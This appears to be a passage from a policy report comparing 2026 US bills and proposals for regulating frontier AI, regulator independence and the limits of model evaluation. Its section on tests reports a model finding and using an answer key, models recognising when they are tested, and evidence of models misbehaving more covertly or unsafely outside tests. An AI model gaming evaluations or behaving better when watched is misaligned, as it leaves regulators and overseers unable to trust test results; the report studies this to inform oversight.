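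The NRA's later decisions reveal more about its independence, because by then public fear had faded and ministers wanted reactors restarted. It accepted the government's policy on reactor lifetimes, but refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart and stopped its review of Hamaoka. This suggests that it is independent in individual cases but less so on general policy. Nobody can say how much of this comes from the 2012 act, because no comparable country had such an accident and kept its old regulator.

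Opinion polls don't settle the matter either, because they usually cover nuclear power rather than the NRA. In February 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found 51% of respondents in favour of restarting reactors and 42% against, the paper's first majority in favour since the accident. Rising fuel bills probably explain much of the change. According to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), the governor of Shizuoka, where the plant stands, said the Hamaoka scandal had damaged trust in Chubu and the nuclear industry, but he asked the central government for strict screening. He, at least, still seemed to think that regulators could screen plants properly.

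### Checking evidence from AI companies and users

An applicant for access to an AI model could selectively report results as Chubu did, for example by testing its security 50 times and submitting the best 20 results. AI developers could do the same with safety tests, since a model can give different answers to the same question. An access authority could fix the number of tests in advance and require every result, or run some of the tests itself. It should also have a confidential reporting channel for employees of developers and certificate holders, and the law should protect those who use it.

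The burden of proof applied at Tsuruga would work badly for certifying access to AI models. No hospital can rule out that an employee will misuse a model, so an authority that demanded such proof would have to refuse every applicant. It could instead ask applicants to show that they had taken specified precautions, and limit what a dishonest employee could do before someone noticed.

A no-return rule would be easier to copy. Congress could bar the authority's staff from moving to offices in the Commerce Department or the White House that promote American AI. The rule should apply from the first day to everyone who works on applications, and Congress would have to pay them well enough to accept having fewer jobs open to them later.

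## AI bills and proposals of 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three major bills that would let the government block dangerous frontier models. All three would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June directive against Anthropic. The bills cover the release of models and, in part, companies' internal use of them, but none appears to let a hospital or university apply for access. Martijn Rasser's proposed review agency would be more independent of the president, but it would also evaluate models rather than users.

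### From one draft to three bills

On June 4, eight days before the directive, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have established CAISI by statute in the Commerce Department, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. The centre would have had to both reduce national security risks from AI and speed up its secure adoption, much the same mix of jobs that Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

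The draft described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's budget. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. CAISI would have licensed private firms, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest developers. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block the release, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The article defended using private firms on the ground that the necessary tests do not exist yet.

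The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought this provision would make it do more harm than good. The sponsors then broke up the draft. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared a House committee in July but had not reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

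On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Also on November 19, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and draft text followed on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

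*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, the clearest such requirement of the three. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials set binding safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and has no binding federal standards.

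### The designs side by side

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, so the revision may differ on some points. The entries for the MONITOR and SAFE AI acts are based on Hashim and colleagues. The entry for the Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, is based on *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The entry for the outline by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is based on Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

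| Proposal | Who decides | Release or users | Choosing and dismissing leaders | Money | Deadlines | Written findings | Emergency powers | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Commerce centre licenses verifiers; a court can block a model | Release | Commerce secretary appoints director | $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029 | Verifiers report at least twice a year | Verifiers' reports | Attorney general can go to court | The court itself decides |
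| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Release, development and internal use | Secretary appoints an under secretary; president can dismiss the secretary | No dedicated fund in the official summary | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Required for final orders | Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | After a final order; constitutional claims at any time |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Release | President can dismiss the commerce secretary | – | – | – | Government can block dangerous models | – |
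| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Commerce secretary and CAISSI | Release, internal use and pace of development | President can dismiss the commerce secretary | – | Most rules start after 18 months | – | Secretary can halt models almost immediately after enactment | – |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | – | Testing before release | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei's outline | Government, using independent tests | Training, internal use and release | – | – | Possible wait of 60–90 days before a model helps build its successor | Companies' risk assessments | Government can block unsafe models | – |
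| Rasser's agency | New statutory agency | Release | Fixed terms | Protected appropriations | 72 hours for emergencies, 30 days for a determination | Required | Temporary order | Yes |

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts therefore leave the decision to the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. The June draft also had the department license verifiers, but a judge with constitutional protection from dismissal would have decided whether to block a model. The sponsors dropped that safeguard in July, when the FRONTIER Act gave the secretary the power to block models. A secretary can act faster than a court, which matters if a model is about to cause harm.

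Other bills would give authority to different parts of the executive branch. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes models a company has not offered to others and incidents during structured tests. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that breach began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

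Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline would protect companies from the open-ended delay that Custodia suffered at the Fed, but an understaffed agency that missed it would let dangerous models through.

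Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework with no bill text yet, comes closest in form to a chartered authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, that would license AI companies and manage tests of high-risk systems. But it would charter only companies worth less than $1 billion. Larger companies, such as OpenAI, would need Congress's approval to operate, which would expose the decision to politics. Every charter would need renewing after ten years.

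### One kind of user the proposals do cover

Several of these proposals would regulate what developers do with their own models before release, closing the gap that Hassabis's plan leaves for models used only internally. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before a company used it internally. CAISSI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

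Amodei's outline, published on November 30, has a similar aim. Companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using one internally, and independent evaluators would work inside them with much the same access as employees. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a better one. It would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and behaviour.

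Anthropic's earlier proposal was much weaker than its November outline. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. The November outline at least gives the government a clear power to block such a model.

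### What an emergency order would involve

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the commerce secretary emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

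If this bill had been law on June 12 and Lutnick had used it against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he could have started with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. Normally he would first have had to warn Anthropic and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If he thought there was no time, he could have skipped this step by explaining why in writing. He would have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, but he would not have had to publish it.

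Anthropic would have had until June 22 to ask for a hearing. Lutnick, or a hearing officer he chose, would then have had 30 days to decide, with the burden on the government to justify the order. The provisional order would have lapsed by July 27 unless he replaced it with a final order, supported by a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding on the facts at that time.

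Before a final order was issued, a court could have reviewed the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The real shutdown ended on June 30, so a similar one could begin and end before a judge reviewed it. The bill would also guarantee a hearing only to the developer, not to customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued after losing access to Fable 5.

The definition of catastrophic risk would have protected Anthropic more. If, as the company said, the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find, Lutnick would have struggled to link it to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He would also have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and say what Anthropic could do to end the restriction.

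Another clause makes these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to stop an official who tried another route. Congress could copy this clause to stop a president from using export controls to bypass an access authority. But the clause applies only to restrictions imposed because of such a risk. Lutnick's letter relied partly on the risk from foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could claim that this was a separate reason, which the clause didn't cover.

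The secretary must consult the under secretary, who would run the new office, but keeps the final say throughout. The secretary could probably also restrict a model to a named list of customers. This list would be similar to Annex A, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no criteria for choosing the customers.

### Rasser's agency and the facts of June 12

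Rasser wants Congress to provide for both model evaluation and a legal power to restrict models, but to keep the two separate. Without that power, officials would turn to export controls even if they had a trusted evaluator, and giving them the power without the evaluator could let them act on unproven claims. The agency he proposes would use CAISI as its technical core. He accepts that CAISI is too exposed to politics today, so he would give it fixed leadership terms, protected funding and a duty to publish written findings.

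The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. In an emergency, a temporary order would follow a 72-hour review. Independent experts would then check the agency's finding before the written determination, which would be due within 30 days. Without that determination, the order would lapse. The government would have the burden of proof throughout, and a company could go to court.

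According to Rasser, the scramble in June began about 24 hours before Lutnick's letter, when Amazon's finding reached the Treasury secretary. Under Rasser's procedure, the emergency review could have started on Thursday afternoon, June 11, and would have ended by Sunday afternoon, June 14. Reviewers would have tried to reproduce the jailbreak and asked Anthropic how it could be fixed. Both models would presumably have stayed available during the review, since the temporary order comes after it.

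If the reviewers could reproduce the jailbreak but did not yet know how dangerous it was, the agency might have told Anthropic on June 14 to patch the flaw and watch for attempts to exploit it, the remedy Rasser suggests for a narrow jailbreak. Outside experts would then have tested whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not get from other public models. The agency would have had to issue its written determination by July 14, counting from the order.

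If the experts had agreed with Anthropic, the order would have ended and Fable 5 would probably have stayed available. If they had found a serious danger, the agency could have imposed stricter conditions on the model's release, and Anthropic could have challenged those conditions in court. The company would have known what the government believed and why, and the public would have seen at least a summary. Legion's main argument, that no statute supported the directive, would no longer have applied, and a judge could have concentrated on the evidence.

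But the restrictions might not have ended sooner under the agency. Lutnick lifted his controls on June 30, two weeks before the agency's deadline, and a court might have taken longer than 30 days to rule. If Amazon had been right about a severe danger, leaving the models online over a weekend could also have caused serious harm. The agency would need the power to stop the most dangerous uses within hours, on weaker evidence, while it carried out the 72-hour review.

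The lapse rule has a similar weakness. It stops officials from keeping a model offline by doing nothing, but it could let a dangerous model return because the validator was slow. The rule would also protect companies very little if the agency could issue a new order on the same facts the next day. The FRONTIER Act forbids reissuing provisional orders in this way, and Rasser's statute should do the same.

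The agency's leaders would have had fixed terms, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably have dismissed them anyway. The administration would still have been in dispute with Anthropic over military use. Unless Congress had also blocked other legal routes, Lutnick could have ignored the agency and sent the same letter.

Rasser's emergency procedure also would not have settled who should use Mythos 5, because it is for judging a model's dangers, not applicants' fitness to use it. If the agency had allowed only a limited release, someone would still have had to choose the roughly 100 organisations on Annex A.

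### Capture by the large companies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that the leading companies want rules they can afford to follow and their competitors cannot. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes a milder version from Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but points out that cheaper models threaten their business. A September report by Firefox maker Mozilla put the best models with downloadable weights only a little over four months behind the leading closed ones.

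The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has also warned of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that keep rivals out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act gives the suspicion some basis. President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in September, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The two complaints are compatible, because strict rules could hurt the leading companies and hurt smaller ones more, but the size of each effect depends on a bill's details.

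The FRONTIER Act's sponsors call it a "risk-based framework" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Act's thresholds are a good answer to the charge of regulatory capture. Under the July text, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a verifier, while a start-up would face lighter duties or none. The weakness is that officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a cheaper method let a small company build an equally dangerous model, Congress would have to change the law before that company needed a verifier.

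### A political licensing office

Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, officials could hold back a company they disliked by not deciding on its licence. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill could still be an improvement if it introduced published criteria and deadlines. Otherwise, Congress would be giving clear legal authority to the kind of pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in June, which lacked that authority.

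The sponsors' public answers are mostly about why the companies need oversight. Schiff says profit and global competition make voluntary safeguards too weak, because a careful company falls behind its rivals (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). This is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not show that a commerce secretary would apply them fairly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and "targeted" emergency powers. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, says it would also bring in outsiders to check the companies' work, but these promises do not change who makes the final decision.

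Rasser addresses the problem of capture more directly. He thinks it already happened in June, so he compares his proposed agency with that episode rather than with a perfect regulator. He is right that written findings and outside validation would make favouritism harder to hide. He is less convincing on protected appropriations, since a later Congress could cut them.

Any of these offices would also need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal, warned that a requirement to pass government review is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It added that with about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private verifiers. That argument favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, if Congress funds them.

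### Objections that the bills are too weak

Some critics want much tougher laws. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, and Casar dismissed Amodei's outline, saying "Laws are better" than blog posts. In September, organisations including Public Citizen and Consumer Reports demanded in a letter to the Senate that, at a minimum, the government rather than the companies set mandatory and enforceable standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would meet this demand, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not.

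Even the SAFE AI Act would leave most of its rules inactive for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, so for more than a year the secretary could halt models with little guidance, because most of the standards for judging them would not yet apply. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring outside validation of every emergency order from the first day.

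All three December bills would let stricter state laws stand. The technology industry objects to this because it wants a single set of national rules. Its trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

### Prospects in the new Congress

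Democrats will take control of both houses in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, wants to pass his kill switch bill before the current Congress ends.

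In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISSI, write federal safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This would again keep much of the work inside the Commerce Department. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation in favour of voluntary commitments. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three December bills with support from both parties, had one Republican sponsor.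 A president is also more likely to sign a bill that gives new powers to the commerce secretary than one that gives them to an authority outside presidential control.

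## Which features made regulators credible

Regulators have relied on nine main safeguards to convince people that they will apply their stated criteria under pressure. None is enough by itself. For each, the table gives a body that kept its credibility with the safeguard and a body that lost credibility despite having it.

| Feature | Kept credibility with it | Lost credibility despite it |
|---|---|---|
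| Leaders protected from dismissal | Federal Reserve, which resisted the president's demands for rate cuts in early 2026 | NRC, which let Davis-Besse keep running in 2002 |
| Protected money | Bank of England, funded by a levy on banks | PCAOB, whose inspection lists leaked to KPMG |
| Narrow mandate | PCAOB, whose inspections made investors trust company accounts more | FINRA, which missed the Madoff and Stanford frauds partly because of limits on its authority |
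| Separation from promotion | Japan's NRA, which stopped the Hamaoka review although ministers wanted reactors running | NRC, before Three Mile Island |
| Published criteria | Japan's NRA, which applied its rule on active faults to Tsuruga 2 | British Treasury, whose inflation target investors doubted from 1992 to 1997 |
| Skilled staff | NRC, whose rules many foreign regulators used as a guide | Atomic Energy Commission, which hid its own researchers' results |
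| Written reasons | Bank of England, which publishes its minutes and votes | Kansas City Fed, whose reasons left the Board's role in Custodia's case unclear |
| Appeal | FINRA, which most judges have accepted because the SEC can reverse its penalties | FINRA again, in Frank Black's 14-year case |
| A result outsiders can check | Bank of England, judged against published inflation figures | Federal Reserve, when inflation reached about 12% in 1974 |

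Each body had several of these features at once, so we can't isolate the effect of any one from these examples. They do suggest that protection from dismissal and protected funding limit what politicians can do to a regulator. These protections don't keep companies from influencing it, as Davis-Besse and the KPMG leak showed.

Published criteria, written reasons and appeals make favouritism in individual cases easier to expose, provided the record is complete. Results that outsiders can check help them notice failure, though they don't prevent it. In 1974, for example, any shopper could see that prices were rising too fast. By contrast, Japan's old nuclear regulator kept no records of its concerns about a tsunami, and most people learned of the danger from the Fukushima accident.

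Investors trusted the Bank of England even though Parliament could easily end its independence, which is hard to explain if legal protection matters most to credibility. Political scientists have tried to measure how much a regulator's independence in practice depends on the law.

### Independence in law and in practice

Researchers can rarely observe a minister putting pressure on a regulator, so they look for indirect signs. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They measured vulnerability, the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of chief executive, and turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. An average stay of five years, for example, gives a turnover of 0.2. They combined the two measures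 into a single score for actual independence.

They used each regulator's statute to score its legal independence on items such as term length, grounds for dismissal and budget control. They weighted the items with a statistical model from Hanretty and Koop's earlier study of 175 agencies, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. They left out who appoints the agency's head, which earlier indexes had counted, because the answers did not fit the pattern of the other items.

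After adjusting for differences between countries, Hanretty and Koop found that legal independence had a modest effect on regulators' actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence, roughly the typical gap between a regulator and the average, raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had roughly twice the effect. Regulators were also more independent where politicians needed more parties or institutions to agree before they could act.

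The effect of the law is fragile. Legal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated before the adjustments, and the effect was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six. A chief executive can also stay for years by pleasing ministers rather than by being independent, although the biographies of the longest-serving ones gave little sign of this.

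Governments seldom dismissed regulators. Much more often, they declined to reappoint them when their terms ended. The head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading lost his post this way, and some observers said the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries. Congress could remove this pressure by giving an access authority's members a single nonrenewable term. *Slaughter* does not appear to prevent that, though the president could still dismiss a member before the term ended.

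*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes a more detailed measure, which Maggetti applied to 16 European regulators. It covers how often people move between the regulator and politics or industry, how often the regulator meets with either, and who influences the regulator's budget and rules. Differences in legal independence explained only about 5% of the differences in actual independence from politicians. Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice, while Germany's was more independent than its statute suggested. A study of 16 regulators could easily miss a modest effect, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the larger study.

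Older regulators in Maggetti's research tended to be more independent of politicians, which would be a disadvantage for a new authority, but Hanretty and Koop found no effect of age. Regulators that worked closely with their counterparts in other European countries were more independent of the industries they regulated. Gilardi and Maggetti warn that independence does not guarantee competence. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and was independent in law and in practice, but failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

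The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains agencies' independence by their reputation. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) applies this idea to public agencies in general. If many different groups value an agency's work, interfering with it is politically damaging. Carpenter's best-known example is the US Post Office in the early twentieth century, which had such broad support in both parties that it could start programmes elected officials had not initially wanted. The support has to come from varied groups, because an agency that depends on a single clientele is closer to being captured.

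Carpenter's theory fits the Fed's success against President Truman in 1951, which required no change in the law. The theory also suggests that an access authority's first difficult cases would matter a great deal. If the authority published convincing reasons for refusing a certificate to a powerful company, or for granting one to a company the White House disliked, other applicants would have some evidence that it followed its criteria.

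### The practical case for executive control

The Supreme Court bases its argument for presidential control on the Constitution, but there are also practical reasons to let the president's officials decide who may use the most dangerous models.

Officials in the executive branch have information that an outside authority would lack. Suppose a small security firm with good references applies to use a model that finds software flaws, and an informant has told an intelligence agency that a foreign government secretly controls the firm. An authority that saw only the application would approve it. If the authority knew about the informant and explained its refusal honestly, it could get the informant killed. An official can leave the firm off the list without saying why.

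Officials can also act quickly. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter in June. If attackers had already been using the jailbreak against hospitals, few people would have wanted to wait for a five-member commission to hold a hearing.

Access to AI models matters in foreign policy too. A president might offer an ally's banks access to a model in return for tighter controls on chip exports to China. If an independent authority certified those banks during the talks, the president would lose some leverage.

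Finally, voters need someone to blame if a certified user causes a disaster. Hanretty and Koop note that politicians can use independent regulators to shift blame. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) argue in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* that a good reputation can make the problem worse. Elected officials may find it too politically risky to challenge a popular agency, even if the public overestimates its expertise.

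Experts can't settle every question. They might estimate how much releasing a model more widely would raise the risk of a cyberattack, but voters and their representatives should decide whether the benefits to research justify that risk. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Separation of Powers* argues that even undisputed facts don't automatically determine policy. White House supervision may also improve an agency's work. *The sad myth of independent agencies*, from the conservative think tank AEI, says that independent agencies have often lagged in economic analysis.

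### Replies to the case for executive control

The need for secret intelligence justifies giving the intelligence agencies a part in decisions, but not necessarily the final decision. They could send the authority a classified objection, and a judge could review it in private. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, staffed by ordinary federal judges, already reviews secret surveillance requests this way. But that court usually hears only from the government. A rejected applicant would likewise be unable to answer evidence it had never seen, and nobody has a good solution to this problem.

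Secrecy also tends to spread beyond the information that needs it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating AI access as a security matter removes it from the usual expectations of debate and oversight. The government could have published its criteria for Annex A and kept its tests classified, as De Mooy recommends, and still protected an informant.

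The need for speed supports giving one official the power to suspend access for a few days. It is a weaker reason to let officials choose users without published criteria, since the government took two weeks to approve the organisations on Annex A. It is hard to decide how much evidence to require in an emergency, because waiting could let an attack continue, but a mistaken suspension could leave hospitals without a model they use to defend themselves.

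The president could set general foreign policy rules for each country and leave individual applications to the authority. This would rule out some deals over particular companies. But using access as a bargaining chip may also make allies hesitate to depend on American models, since they could lose access at short notice.

The argument about blame fits 2026 poorly. Officials denied approving releases while reportedly planning to approve the companies' partners, so voters couldn't tell whom to hold responsible. Voters also weigh many issues in presidential elections, and a second-term president cannot run again. But an authority's commissioners would not face voters either, so elected officials would still need to set its goals openly and answer for them.

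Executive control also makes rules harder to predict. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic thought the government's demands in June were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. The companies had an interest in saying so, but businesses generally find it hard to plan around changing demands. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* accepts that White House review can make policy more consistent across agencies, but warns that it ties rules to shifting political priorities. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use control over access to punish enemies.

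### Tests that may not predict real behaviour

An access authority would have to judge models as well as users, because it should be stricter with applicants for more dangerous models. Its tests would be less reliable than those of most of the regulators above. Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no settled science" of assessing frontier models. Some tests no longer distinguish between models because so many get top marks, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in June that the evaluation methods and certified assessors that OpenAI's proposal relies on do not exist yet.

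A test can also measure the wrong thing, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), this problem has received little attention in AI testing. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic. During a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test, found the answer key and used it, so its answers revealed little about how well it could research an ordinary question.

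Many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of models being tested and 333 of people really using them, and asked questions about whether each record came from a test. The models' scores were equivalent to picking the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they behave differently when they do.

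If a model does behave better in tests, an authority could approve something dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between the two settings the Evaluation Differential:

D = T − U

Here T is how often a model does something in tests, U is how often it does so in real use, and D is T − U. As a made-up example, suppose the authority will accept a model that schemes against its users at most 10% of the time. A model that schemes in 5% of tests seems to pass. But if D is −20 percentage points, the model schemes 5 − (−20) = 25% of the time in real use and should have failed.

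An examiner has to report a model's behavior in tests and in real use separately, because averaging the two can hide a difference between them, however many tests are run. For example, a model that always behaves safely in tests and never in real use would score 50% across equal numbers of tests and real cases. A model that behaves safely half the time in both would get the same score.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. But this comparison doesn't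 show that suspecting a test caused the safer behaviour. In one case the model wrote that the task looked like a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but it still carried out the instruction.

Monitoring real use would help an authority check its tests, and developers of hosted models already have records of that use. For some dangers, though, the authority would have only test results. Examiners can ask a model to help with a biological weapon, but they can't responsibly wait for real attempts to compare with its answers.

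### Changing models, scarce experts and secret results

Even a good test can go out of date, because a developer may retrain the model or a customer may connect it to new tools. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. This makes sense for products that change so often, but Arthur Andersen passed a review of that kind, so an AI authority would also need to test samples of the models themselves.

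An AI authority would also struggle to find people who could evaluate frontier models. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) says that most such researchers work for the companies that build the models, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. The non-profit tester METR gets early access to some models, and computing credits, from companies whose models it assesses. Testers without such a relationship are often refused full access. The NRC also recruited people from the industry it regulated, but it could draw on several reactor manufacturers, dozens of power companies and the navy. An AI authority could recruit from only a few leading developers, which it would then have to judge.

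*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to developers' non-public information. That would let auditors check companies' claims for themselves, but it would not produce more people qualified to do so. Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' education in return for a period of work as evaluators, as the intelligence agencies do, though this would take years.

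An AI authority could not publish some of its most important evidence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety. Government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results, so buyers can compare vehicles and engineers can question the methods. But publishing exactly how an AI model broke into a power company's network would help attackers. Paul, Weiss notes that the government may never release the benchmarks it uses under the June order. As a partial remedy, a second laboratory with security clearance could repeat some of the tests and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion.

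Users would be easier to assess than models. An inspector can check whether a hospital vets its staff, keeps records and revokes former employees' access, much as regulators do for radioactive sources. The authority could be fairly confident in the results of these checks even while its estimates of a model's dangers remained rough.

### What Congress can secure

Congress can write most of the nine features into a statute. After *Slaughter*, it can still give an authority a narrow mandate and require published criteria, written reasons and court review. It can fund the authority through a standing fee, though a later Congress could cut it. It can also keep promoting AI out of the authority's mandate, but a president who controls both the authority and the Commerce Department could still press the authority to help American companies.

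A statute can do less to secure qualified staff and results that outsiders can check. Congress can allow high salaries, but these would not immediately increase the number of qualified evaluators. The authority could publish figures on delays and appeals, but they would be a much poorer measure of its performance than the inflation rate is of a central bank's.

Protection from dismissal is the hardest feature to obtain, at least for leaders who make binding decisions. Federal judges have this protection and could hear appeals, but they can't run a licensing office, and they act only after someone brings a case.

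A private body is another way to keep decision-makers independent of the president. Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. But a private body, like FINRA, could make binding decisions only under the supervision of a government agency, which the president would probably control. A body that only tested models and published its opinions would need less supervision, but companies could ignore it.

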